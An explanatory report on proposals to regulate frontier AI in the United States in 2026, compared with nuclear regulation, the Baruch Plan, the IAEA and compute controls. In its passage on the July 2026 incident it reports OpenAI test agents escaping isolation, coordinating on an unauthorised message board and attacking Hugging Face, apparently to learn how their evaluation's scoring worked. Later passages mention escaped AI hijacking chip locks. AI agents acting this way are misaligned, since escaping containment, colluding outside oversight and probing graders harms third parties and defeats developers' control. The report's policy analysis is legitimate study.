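Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, with a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had working rules. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the bill's prison sentences of up to 20 years with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI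 in the US*, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models, and approval before each release. The department would grant both.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Representative Jayapal's plan to require every AI company to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years. A new authority would charter companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would approve the rest. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. High-risk systems would have to be proven safe in government test facilities before release.

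| Proposal | What it covers | Power to block | Independence | Penalties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | AI companies | Emergency orders, perhaps licences | Five members, probably without protection from dismissal | Civil penalties | Essay |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | The most capable models | Yes, subject to challenge in court | None, since a cabinet secretary would hold the main powers | Unsettled | Talks stalled in September |
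| Sanders-Casar bill | Development and release of advanced models | Authorisation, approval before release, shutdown orders | None, since it creates a cabinet department | Prison, forfeiture, loss of the right to operate | In committee |
| Jayapal's charters | AI companies and high-risk systems | Charters, approval before release, shutdown orders | A new authority paid for by charter fees | Civil penalties, orders to break up a company | Framework without bill text |

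Jayapal takes national banks as her model, but the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official, grants their charters without a vote in Congress. Many American state legislatures chartered banks one at a time in the early nineteenth century, and favouritism and bribery helped persuade the states to adopt general rules instead. A vote on each large AI company would invite similar lobbying. A company's market value is also a poor guide to the danger of its models, since a medical software firm may be worth $2 billion and a reckless developer much less.

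### One model under two laws

Suppose a developer plans a new frontier model, and during testing the model escapes its isolated test environment and attacks another company's computers.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the strictest design, the developer could not start until the new department existed and had published its rules. This might take years because the department, unlike the NRC, would not inherit staff and rules from a predecessor. The developer would then apply for authorisation, and officials would monitor the model throughout its life. The bill lists unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities, so after the escape the department would supervise the removal of that ability. Nobody knows how to reliably remove an ability from a trained model, or how to confirm that it is gone. If the developer succeeded, it would need approval to release the model, and the department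 could still order the model offline later.

Sanders and Casar define superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, that might already describe some frontier models, although the sponsors presumably mean something more powerful. The department would have to supervise the destruction of any system that met the definition, so a developer could lose a model worth billions because of a phrase that reasonable people would apply differently.

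The Senate draft is the least restrictive of the four designs in the table. The developer would train the model without asking anyone's permission, and would have to decide what its duty of care required. After the escape, it would presumably try to fix the problem. The commerce secretary could ask for evidence of reasonable precautions or send auditors. If the secretary did neither, the developer could release the model at any time. If the government tried to block the release, the developer could go to court, where a judge would have to assess a technical dispute that might divide the best experts.

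The strict law requires official approval before developers can proceed, while the light law lets them proceed unless officials object. An understaffed department would therefore halt the industry under the strict law and let dangerous models through under the light one. The AEC also required prior approval, but pressure to license quickly often produced results closer to those of the light law.

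### The position in December 2026

The main federal arrangement is a voluntary accord that President Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) says the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but leaves room for future regulation. The accord is not legally binding, though NDTV Profit reported at the time that Trump called it morally binding.

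Trump also promised to appoint an overseer. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton once led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can fine companies and take them to court, but the accord gives him neither power.

Congress has passed none of the proposals. On 16 September Senator Kennedy tried to pass a bill requiring every advanced model to have a "kill switch" that its developer could use in an emergency. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), his fellow Republican Rand Paul objected that the requirement might apply to search engines and medical software. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

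Two weeks later, another Republican objection stopped Warner's bill, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Kennedy had asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, so his failure is weak evidence of how a full vote would go. The stalled talks between party leaders are a worse sign for legislation. By 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the negotiators would even introduce a bill before the election.

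Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. That figure overstates support for a frontier regulator, because some voters were probably thinking about electricity bills or construction near their homes. A more specific AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

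The new majorities do not agree on a plan. AP lists federal safety standards, independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports among the leading ideas, but lawmakers still disagree about whether federal rules should replace state laws. Trump said in September that existing authorities were adequate, which suggests he would veto a new regulator. Congress would then need two thirds of each house to pass it. Unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote to override him, a new commission with real powers is unlikely before his term ends in January 2029. Incident reporting has a better chance, since it costs companies little and already appears in a bill with Republican support.

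### Commissioners the president can dismiss

Congress probably could not copy the AEC or the NRC exactly. The law protected commissioners of both agencies from dismissal over policy, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot give this protection to members of the Federal Trade Commission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so he must be able to dismiss the officials who use it. The Court treated making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive power. The AEC did some of these things and the NRC still does, so the NRC's protection is probably invalid too, although the Court did not rule on it.

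The decision overturned *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 precedent. Congress created the AEC in 1946 with the same limits on removing commissioners that it set for many other independent agencies.

On the same day, the Court upheld similar protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing its "distinct historical tradition". Justice Amy Coney Barrett had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, but she wrote that the two decisions were in "serious tension", as Talking Points Memo reported. A new AI commission could not use the exception because it would have no such tradition.

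Sunstein doubts that Congress could make his commission independent. He suggests that a president might publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, though nobody could enforce the promise. Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in 2025 despite statutory limits on removal. A president willing to ignore a statute is unlikely to keep a promise, especially a predecessor's.

The Congressional Research Service mentions that Congress could also require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission can act. Suppose an AI commission had five members, no more than three from the president's party, and needed four votes to license a model. If the president dismissed the two opposition members, the remaining three could not license anything until the Senate confirmed replacements. Every company waiting for a decision would then have a reason to complain to the president.

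The same voting rule would have the opposite effect if the commission used stop orders. If it needed four votes to block a model, it could block nothing after the two dismissals, which would suit a president who wanted more releases. Voting rules can therefore protect a safety regulator only if developers need its permission. They also slow the regulator down and might invite a new legal challenge. An AI law could require a broad majority to grant a licence but let the chairman alone issue a short-term emergency order.

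The FRONTIER Act raises a different legal question because the commerce secretary would appoint its under secretary. The Court has allowed Congress to restrict the removal of some lower-ranking officials, and *Slaughter* left their position unclear. But the Court had previously described that exception as covering officials with limited duties and no policymaking authority. An official who writes rules for the whole frontier AI industry would probably not fit that description, and would still work for a secretary whom the president can dismiss.

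State officials may be the best remaining source of independent enforcement, since no president can fire them. Jayapal's plan would let state attorneys general enforce the federal requirements and let states adopt stricter ones. The Senate draft would block state enforcement on some of the gravest risks. Companies would benefit from consistent rules, but no one else could enforce those rules if a president chose not to.

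The loss of protected tenure matters less to industry's influence over a regulator. AEC commissioners had protected tenure and still licensed reactors too quickly, because they and the Joint Committee wanted nuclear power to succeed. Tenure might protect the leaders of an AI regulator from a president who wants faster releases, but it would not stop them from allowing releases too quickly because they wanted AI to succeed.

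Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in *Slaughter* that Congress might need a two-thirds majority to take powers back from these agencies, because a president would probably veto the attempt. Powers over AI would be just as hard to recover, so Congress has good reason to define emergency powers narrowly and make them expire.

### Capture and existing agencies

When Altman asked for licensing in 2023, critics suspected that he wanted to keep smaller competitors out. Licensing can do this even if nobody intends it. A review that cost a developer $10 million would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run but double the cost of a $10 million one. A regulator can exempt models trained with less than a set amount of compute, though companies would lobby over the threshold.

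Altman's change of mind in 2025 is some evidence against the simplest version of this suspicion, because he would have had less reason to turn against prior approval if it clearly favoured OpenAI. Large companies could still benefit from a weak federal regulator whose rules overrode stricter state laws, so a federal regulator would not necessarily be an improvement, even if the case for regulation is strong.

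Auditors under the FRONTIER Act could also be captured, because a private auditor with only a handful of possible customers has a reason to please them. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they were paid by the banks whose securities they rated. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether the auditors remained independent. These reports would help Congress notice capture, but Congress would still have to decide how to respond.

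The Trump administration and many companies would rather rely on the agencies that already regulate medicines, aircraft and banks. According to Forkast, all members of the G20 endorsed the Carolina Principles in September, which advise against creating regulators specifically for AI. The approach also has some support among Democrats, two of whom introduced the *Sectoral AI Governance Act of 2026* in the House in June. LegiScan (2026) lists the bill as awaiting committee action.

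For most uses of AI, this seems right. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) knows more about prescriptions than any AI commission would, which answers Paul's question about doctors and kill switches. But existing agencies regulate products in their own fields, and a frontier model may be dangerous before it becomes a product. No medical or aviation regulator would be responsible for an agent that escaped from a test and attacked a software company.

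Nuclear regulation already divides work between agencies. Hospitals need permission from the NRC or a state to hold many radioactive materials, while the FDA approves radioactive drugs. An AI commission could likewise examine the most capable models for dangers such as weapons assistance or escape, and leave the FDA to judge a medical product built on one of them. The two agencies would sometimes disagree about who was responsible for a fault, but at least one would have examined the model itself.

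### An AI Hiroshima

Sceptics often say that Congress will not create a powerful AI regulator because AI has had no Hiroshima, but the AEC's history only partly supports them. Congress created the AEC through the 1946 Act, within a year of the bombing, and nobody in the debate doubted what the technology could do. However, Congress rewrote the law in 1954 and again in 1974 without a reactor disaster, and Three Mile Island, the accident that led to the NRC's strongest reforms, exposed the public to very little radiation.

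The nearest AI equivalent so far took place between 11 and 13 July 2026, when a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and other AI software. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

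METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. The report found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not pursuing a hostile plan against the company. This makes the episode less sinister but still worrying, because it suggests that agents can be dangerous without malicious goals.

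The Hugging Face attack was less like Hiroshima than like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, a warning before the serious accident at Three Mile Island. The attack killed no one, and the public could not see the damage. It also showed that a developer had lost control of its agents, whereas the Hiroshima bomb worked as its makers intended.

The attack affected politics. Reuters links the pressure on Congress in September to reports of AI agents hacking outside systems and public warnings from researchers who had left AI companies. The Senate talks, Kennedy's kill switch and the White House accord all date from that month. So far the result has been a voluntary agreement and unfinished bills, so an alarming incident seems enough to put regulation on the agenda but not to pass it.

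A release licence alone would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were being tested and had no customers. The Sanders-Casar bill covers models throughout their life, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders extend to development and internal use. The Act's text, in Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, also defines a "critical safety incident" to include loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is harmed. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, this covers any model that breaks out of its test environment. But the commerce secretary could suspend a model only if the risk was imminent and catastrophic, and it is doubtful whether an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would qualify.

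Waiting for a worse incident might produce a stronger law, but not necessarily a better one. The secrecy rules that Congress tightened during the spy scare of 1946 cut off Britain, an ally, from American nuclear information. If Congress legislated in the weeks after an AI catastrophe, it might criminalise useful research or give a president emergency powers that would be hard to revoke.

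## International control, from the Baruch Plan to an IAEA for AI

A federal AI regulator could not stop a developer in another country from training a dangerous model. American officials faced the same problem with the bomb before the AEC existed. In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful, and the State Department needed an American plan to present. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible, but five consultants did most of the work, led by David Lilienthal, later the AEC's first chairman. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them, and the other three came from industry.

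In March 1946, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, by the consultants Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, proposed that one international body own every activity that could lead directly to a bomb.

### Why inspection was not enough

The consultants had started by looking for an inspection system that would work. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as their document is better known, explains that they had to give this up because the facts showed that inspection could not be the main safeguard if nations kept running their own atomic industries.

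The trouble was dual use. If a treaty banned only bombs, an enrichment plant would be legal, and an inspector who found one would have to guess what its owners meant to do with it. Each country would also want plants at least as good as its rivals', in case the treaty collapsed. And the consultants doubted that able scientists would take a job that consisted only of policing other people's work.

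*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium worldwide. It would also run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do research on both weapons and peaceful uses. Countries could operate safer facilities, such as power stations, under its licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because a national enrichment plant would break the rules whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find it. Congress was debating roughly the same monopoly within the United States in the same months.

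In case the plan failed, the Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants too. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode's lessons for AI, point out a technical mistake in the plan. The consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in isotopes that made it useless for bombs and were very hard to remove. Denaturing works less well than they hoped, so the line between safe and dangerous activities was less secure than it looked.

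### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and he rewrote it.

Baruch added punishment, possibly including atomic attack, for any country that broke the rules, and the five permanent members of the Security Council could not veto it. He left mining and refining to private industry. He also wanted the plan to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything comparable.

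Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan to ban atomic weapons first and discuss control afterwards.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | International ownership | International ownership or management, but private mining and refining | National ownership |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed within three months |
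| Violations | A national plant serves as a warning to other states | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punishment under each country's own law, with the veto kept |

In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, although several Americans told him it hardly mattered. The only serious penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, which a UN vote could neither start nor prevent. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, had a better objection. He wrote that the Soviet Union had two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and Baruch was asking it to show both at the start.

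### Why international control failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more causes than were needed to produce it. Some were blunders. Nobody was clearly in charge of American policy, Baruch's advisers knew little about atomic energy, and the scientists who favoured international control spent much of 1946 fighting over the domestic law instead.

But the two governments did not much want an agreement either. The United States had cut its army and relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. General Groves and others expected the American monopoly to last for many years because they thought Soviet industry was primitive and short of good uranium, but the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had warned that the monopoly would end anyway, and that international control would only end it sooner. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after Hiroshima,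 and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

The harder problem was that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown foreigners where to bomb the Soviet programme. Zaidi and Dafoe can't imagine a monitoring scheme that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. They conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They are more certain about American motives than Soviet ones, because historians have had more American records to work with.

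Of these causes, the conflict between transparency and security matters most for AI, because research might ease it. Inspections that revealed fewer secrets would at least have made Stalin's refusal harder to justify, whereas a better negotiator than Baruch would not have changed his mind.

### What the IAEA does

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker body in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, and the IAEA began work in 1957. It owns a small reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, but no mines or enrichment plants. National governments run the dangerous activities, an arrangement the consultants of 1946 thought inspection could not make safe.

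Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it is too simple to say Hiroshima frightened world leaders into creating the agency, as people who cite it as a precedent often suppose. She notes that the agency took more than a decade to set up and that several people involved in early nuclear policy doubted they could stop the spread of weapons at all. Eisenhower wanted to share civilian technology and limit proliferation, but he also wanted to draw attention away from the military atom, make nuclear power respectable and secure American leadership. The agency got the powers that governments would accept rather than those most likely to work.

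Like the AEC, the IAEA has a dual mandate. Its statute requires it to spread the benefits of nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. This combination has done less damage than it did at the AEC, partly because the IAEA does not license reactors and so cannot approve an unsafe one. States also accept inspections partly in return for the agency's help, though that help includes training people in skills that a weapons programme could use.

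The IAEA carries out most of its inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and place all their nuclear material under safeguards. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons and allow inspections only at civilian sites they choose.

The basic method is bookkeeping. A plant's operator records everything that enters and leaves, and takes stock at regular intervals. Inspectors then check a simple sum:

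*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

IAEA inspectors weigh and sample nuclear material themselves, and use seals and cameras to make sure that nobody moves it between visits. Fuel rods are easy to count, but a plant that dissolves used fuel has to measure liquids and powders, and small errors add up. If the plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so the uncertainty amounts to ten bombs' worth. Inspectors use seals and cameras partly because measurement alone is not accurate enough.

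Inspectors can enter a country only if its government has agreed to let them in. If the government obstructs them, the director general tells the agency's board of 35 member countries, which can refer the case to the Security Council. The council can impose sanctions, but any permanent member can veto them. In 1992 samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 the board referred the case to the council. North Korea still left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

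### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the fuel for its research reactors and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites the inspectors never saw, Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium. One of their methods relied on calutrons, huge electromagnets that the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge and that most experts considered obsolete.

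The inspectors' count was correct, because Iraq had not yet taken any of the material they were counting. In practice the system checked only what a government declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a bomb from the reactor fuel before inspectors could discover that it was gone. The Gulf War interrupted the programme. The Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and in June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying calutron parts away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

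In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires countries that adopt it to declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit other places at 24 hours' notice and wipe surfaces to collect traces of enriched uranium, which are very hard to clean away. More than 140 countries now have the protocol in force, but it remains voluntary. Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

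Iran also shows why a government might fear inspection. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked its nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation, and the agency could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The attacks had other causes besides the board's finding, and Israel had its own intelligence. Still, Stalin's worry that foreigners would use what they learned from inspections to choose targets now looks plausible.

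### OpenAI's proposal and its critics

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Companies would first follow such rules voluntarily, and individual countries would then adopt them. Models below the threshold, including open-source ones, would be exempt.

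This agency would be stronger than the IAEA, which cannot order a country to close an unsafe reactor or delay a new one. The power to restrict a model's deployment is closer to what the NRC does within the United States. Even a perfect IAEA record would therefore be evidence only for the inspection half of OpenAI's plan.

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that countries act together only when they agree that a threat is real and on what it is. He wrote that the dangers of nuclear weapons were clear, but nobody had yet established a credible way that AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also found no hard evidence of a catastrophic risk, and feared that talk of one would distract governments from the harm AI was already doing to minorities and other vulnerable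 people.

The objection about evidence has weakened since 2023. OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's computers without being told to, and both Trump and Xi Jinping now talk about keeping AI under human control. None of this proves that AI could destroy humanity, and governments still disagree about which danger they would be inspecting for. But Röhrlich's history suggests that they need less agreement than Stewart thinks, since the IAEA's founders had several motives and expected different things from it.

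Afina and Lewis also make a technical argument, which is harder to answer. A bomb needs special materials that leave measurable traces, so controlling the materials controls the weapon. AI is software and has no such materials. The IAEA's accounting can reveal stolen plutonium because the theft reduces the closing stock, but the same method would miss the copying of a model's weights because the original stays in place. Afina and Lewis would prefer to borrow from drug regulation for domestic rules and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for international ones.

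Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, reply that software runs on physical machines, which need space and energy, and that American export controls on chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment. They add that critics focus too much on differences in safeguards and too little on what made the IAEA effective, which was an expert staff independent enough to contradict powerful members. In 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, although the United States was about to go to war on the opposite claim.

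Bryson was one of the first experts in a weaker body, the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments founded in 2020. The first Trump administration insisted that the partnership should not develop high-level AI norms or policy, and its steering committee took this to mean that experts should not study governance at all. Backovsky and Bryson are right that independence matters. But ElBaradei could contradict Washington because his inspectors had visited the sites and tested samples, and an AI agency with nothing comparable to measure could offer only an opinion.

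### Could inspectors check an AI treaty?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) examines how countries have checked compliance with three types of nuclear agreement, and whether similar methods could work for AI systems whose training takes thousands of specialised chips. Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

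Much of the argument is about preparing in advance. Governments would need affordable ways to check what chips had been used for without exposing a developer's secrets. They would also need to start inspections early, even with an incomplete system, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. The IAEA developed in roughly this way, although governments moved to close its largest gap only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

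Yonadav Shavit described one possible method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). While a model trained, the chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of its weights, a short code that changes if the weights do. The developer would keep a log of the whole run. Inspectors could later repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run in a secure building that both sides trusted, and check whether the fingerprints matched. A small sample would be enough. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the log, checking 60 random stretches would expose it about 95 per cent of the time.

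This would ease the conflict that defeated the Baruch Plan, because inspectors could confirm what a data centre had done without taking a copy of the weights. But it only works for chips the inspectors know about. A country that trained a model in a secret data centre would be repeating what Iraq did at its undeclared sites, and inspectors would need some equivalent of the Additional Protocol to look for it. A truthful log would show how much compute went into a model and perhaps what kind of training it had, but not whether the model was safe. A treaty could therefore limit compute and perhaps kinds of training more easily than capability, which was the real concern behind OpenAI's threshold.

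### Talks between the United States and China

According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), the United States and China held their first AI dialogue under the present administration in September 2026. When Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue. In their official texts, the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, and Beijing calls it the AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

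On 10 November Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports. A day later, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

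Bessent was a little more specific, saying the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would extend the principle Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's account of the meeting mentions no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole.

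Neither government has announced any commitment to accept inspection. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that they have not explained how anyone would monitor their promise on military AI. Compliance would be extremely hard to check, because the same weapon can run with or without a person's approval and look identical from outside.

The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, which needed no inspectors. That summer they also banned nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space, all of which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. An early AI agreement would probably also have to cover things that each side can check on its own. The United States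 can already download and test China's open-weight models, but China can't do the same with the leading American models because their developers don't release the weights.

The IAEA is a poor guide to what might come next, because it has never had to police the weapons programmes of either country. Both admit international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so neither objects to inspection on principle. Data centres are more sensitive because the two countries are competing over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and Beijing objected. If the United States now asked China to declare all its AI chips, the declaration would show Washington how well its export controls were working and where to tighten them. Baruch's uranium survey raised the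 same problem, and China would have good reason to refuse unless Washington opened its own data centres at the same time or offered to relax the controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

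## Fissile material, chips and the number of possible developers

Inspectors count plutonium and enriched uranium because nobody can build a nuclear weapon without one or the other. Counting AI chips would be less useful. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, but the number needed for a given level of ability falls every year, and anyone who obtains a finished model needs very few to run it.

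### Why a bomb design is not enough

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly enough material for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, and a good designer can use less. The Nagasaki bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Physics limits how much further the amount can be reduced, because in too small a piece of material most neutrons escape before they can split another nucleus. The IAEA has kept the same figures for about half a century, although some critics want them lowered.

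Uranium ore has been plentiful since the 1950s, so enrichment is the bottleneck. A plant that left 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste would have to process about six tonnes of natural uranium to obtain one significant quantity. Enriching it would take a year with roughly 6,000 centrifuges of the simple type Iran first installed.

Anyone who has a bomb design still has to produce the fissile material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who ran a smuggling network, sold Libya a weapon design along with centrifuge parts. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, it had the design and thousands of parts, but no useful amount of enriched uranium and no bomb.

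Enrichment has become easier to hide, however. The largest wartime plant at Oak Ridge was half a mile long and used enormous amounts of electricity. Centrifuges do the same work with a few per cent of the power, and Iran built a plant with room for about 3,000 of them inside a mountain near Qom, which Western governments revealed in 2009. Better machines can therefore make an input harder to control even when the amount of material stays fixed.

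### Chips compared with uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Outsiders can often see the data centres that large training runs need. The owner of a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, very few companies can make the chips.

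When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could supply. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre processors. By comparison, each item of dual-use equipment that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Google's own chip, the TPU, has since become a serious competitor to Nvidia's. *Leading AI companies*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, puts TPU shipments at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC also makes TPUs, so manufacturing remains concentrated even as design becomes less so.

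In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare making chips to mining uranium and training a model to enriching it. Both processes are slow and expensive, and both yield a product with safe and harmful uses. They admit the match is inexact, because training does not transform chips the way enrichment transforms uranium. A chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant.

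This correction weakens the analogy considerably. Nuclear inspectors monitor both centrifuges and the uranium they enrich. Controls on compute can track the chips used to train an AI model, but they can't track the model itself, because it is a file and leaves no physical traces.

Sastry and colleagues add that chips are harder for customs officers to find because they give off no radiation, although highly enriched uranium can also be hard to detect, since it is only weakly radioactive and smugglers can shield it. A bigger problem is that an inspector cannot tell by examining a chip whether it has been used to train a dangerous model or to recommend films. With uranium, the inspector can measure how enriched a sample is, which narrows down what its owner intends to do with it.

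Chips could be easier to control than uranium or plutonium in one respect, because manufacturers could build locks into them. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip that holds a digital licence and slows down or stops if a regulator does not renew it. Another design would limit how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside an approved group, so that nobody could join thousands of them into one training cluster. But Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers, or an AI system that had escaped control, might take over these mechanisms, and that whoever legitimately controlled them would have a great deal of power.

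### Data centres and export controls

A data centre that draws more than 100 megawatts is hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 of this size existed in 2023, and most are probably clearly visible in satellite images. An owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody was known to have done this with an AI supercomputer. Analysts who find a data centre still need its owner's records to learn what the chips are doing.

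Export controls are the main attempt so far to restrict AI by restricting chips, and smugglers have got around them. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, or some 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. By comparison, the largest known seizures of smuggled highly enriched uranium, in 1994, were about 3 kilograms each, roughly a tenth of a significant quantity.

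The smuggling allegations against Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, are still unproven. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the restricted list along with six other Southeast Asian companies. Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

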